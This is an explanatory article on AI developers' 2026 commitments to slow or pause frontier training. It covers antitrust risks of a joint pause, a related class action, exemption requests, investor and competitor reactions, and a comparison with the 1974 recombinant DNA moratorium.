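| Anthropic's revised scaling policy, February | Yes, a pause now depends on Anthropic's lead | The text, but Anthropic judges its own lead | None, since it removed an obligation |
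| Anthropic's promise to pause if others do, June | Yes | Nothing until others agree | None so far |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | No | OpenAI's own statements | Two weeks of some training in August, and more in September |
| White House accord, September | The companies signed together | Auditors, but there is no penalty | Little so far |
| Evaluators at Anthropic, October | No | METR's published findings | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
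| Anthropic's delayed pretraining, November | No | A sentence in its prospectus | At least six weeks |

### Would a joint pause be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. If a court agreed, the purpose of the pause would not matter.

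The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. It is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because a violation requires an agreement, and highest if they sign a formal pact. A middle version, in which each company signs its own contract with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, is easier to defend but still resembles a joint restriction. Felstead notes that a pause holds only if companies commit themselves, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defection, and that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

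Safety may not be a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI). They argue that the four companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate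 itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling does not indicate who will win. The plaintiffs will have to show that a few supportive posts on social media amounted to an agreement.

In his September essay, Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had used "moat-digging" to mean that leading companies would protect themselves from competitors through regulation combined with an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought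 existing law left room for cooperation on safety and invited companies to bring him specific concerns. A 2014 policy statement already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the speed of development or the timing of releases.

Altman said companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. He was right about steps such as admitting evaluators or delaying a training run, which require no agreement with a competitor. Antitrust law therefore explains the lack of a formal pact, but not why Google and Meta have not announced delays like Anthropic's. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because complying with it would not count as conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes federal rules, covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators,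 the use of AI to build its successors, and the pace of the frontier.

One of his proposed rules would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of that research for about half the time before its successor arrived, while Anthropic's own 14-day rule would cover about 8% of it. Developers could still use older models for the research throughout. As of 2 December Congress had passed nothing, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

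### Investors and competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. He expected investors to push them to move faster, and AI shares did fall in the week after the essay. OpenAI postponed its offering, citing safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record.

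But Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. The company also joined MSCI's global share indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy, so the rise should not be read as a reward for restraint. Still, investors did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has argued that a slowdown may suit the companies, since each new model costs more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit if spending grew more slowly. If he is right, a joint slowdown would be easier to sustain than Martin's comparison implies, but it would also look more like the collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent.

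Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the leader made no progress during a six-week pause and its rivals kept their speed, it would lose between 12% and 23% of a lead that size. It would lose about a third of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI estimates, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Anthropic's delay therefore mostly risks its position against OpenAI and Google, a loss that a joint pause would prevent. Competition from China would matter more in a longer pause.

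Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. That reaction makes the third step harder, because the same restrictions that reassure Americans about a slowdown make Chinese officials suspicious of it.

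Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, was as suspicious as the Global Times. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he objected to a few powerful companies from one country writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed cost of audits, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, claims that Anthropic's proposals would also restrict open-source models.

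Anthropic's defenders answer that its proposals exempt small companies. The post in The Code mentions that SB 53, a California law the company supported, does not cover firms below $500 million. Amodei says the new federal rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator decide where that line falls. If the regulator sets the threshold low, Sacks's objection is strongest against requirements that cost every company about the same, such as audits. It is weak against a waiting period for the most capable models, which would burden the leaders most and give followers time to catch up. The economist Alex Tabarrok also notes that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, whereas companies have made these proposals in public to a wary audience.

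### The comparison with Asilomar

By October, journalists were looking for precedents. KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) introduces a public radio segment that compared the calls for a slowdown with an earlier halt in scientific research. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the obvious comparison, and the small number of people involved in each case looks encouraging. Eleven people signed the Berg letter calling for the moratorium, and about five executives run the leading AI companies.

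The eleven signatories of the Berg letter ran only a few of the laboratories that could do the experiments, so they had to persuade dozens of others. Slowing AI requires fewer people to agree, because each executive can order a whole company to stop training. But the Berg letter was clearer than the 2026 agreement, since it named the experiments it wanted stopped. The executives agreed only to go slower than they otherwise would, and it is hard to show clearly that a company has broken such a promise.

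An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and much of its market value to a rival, whereas the molecular biologists who paused in 1974 could return to their experiments after seven months with their careers intact. Because the biologists did not sell competing products, they could also publish a joint request to stop without worrying about antitrust law.

AI companies' lack of a common funder matters mainly for maintaining rules after a pause, since the 1974 moratorium held without any conditions from the NIH. The companies raise money from many investors, who expect a return. The closest they have to a common gatekeeper is Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's computing power and signed the White House accord. But unlike the NIH, Nvidia earns more when companies train more models.

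Congress has the power that the NIH once had. Many scientists at Asilomar wanted to keep legislators out. But by the end of November 2026, Amodei was asking Congress for a law because he did not think companies could bind one another without one.
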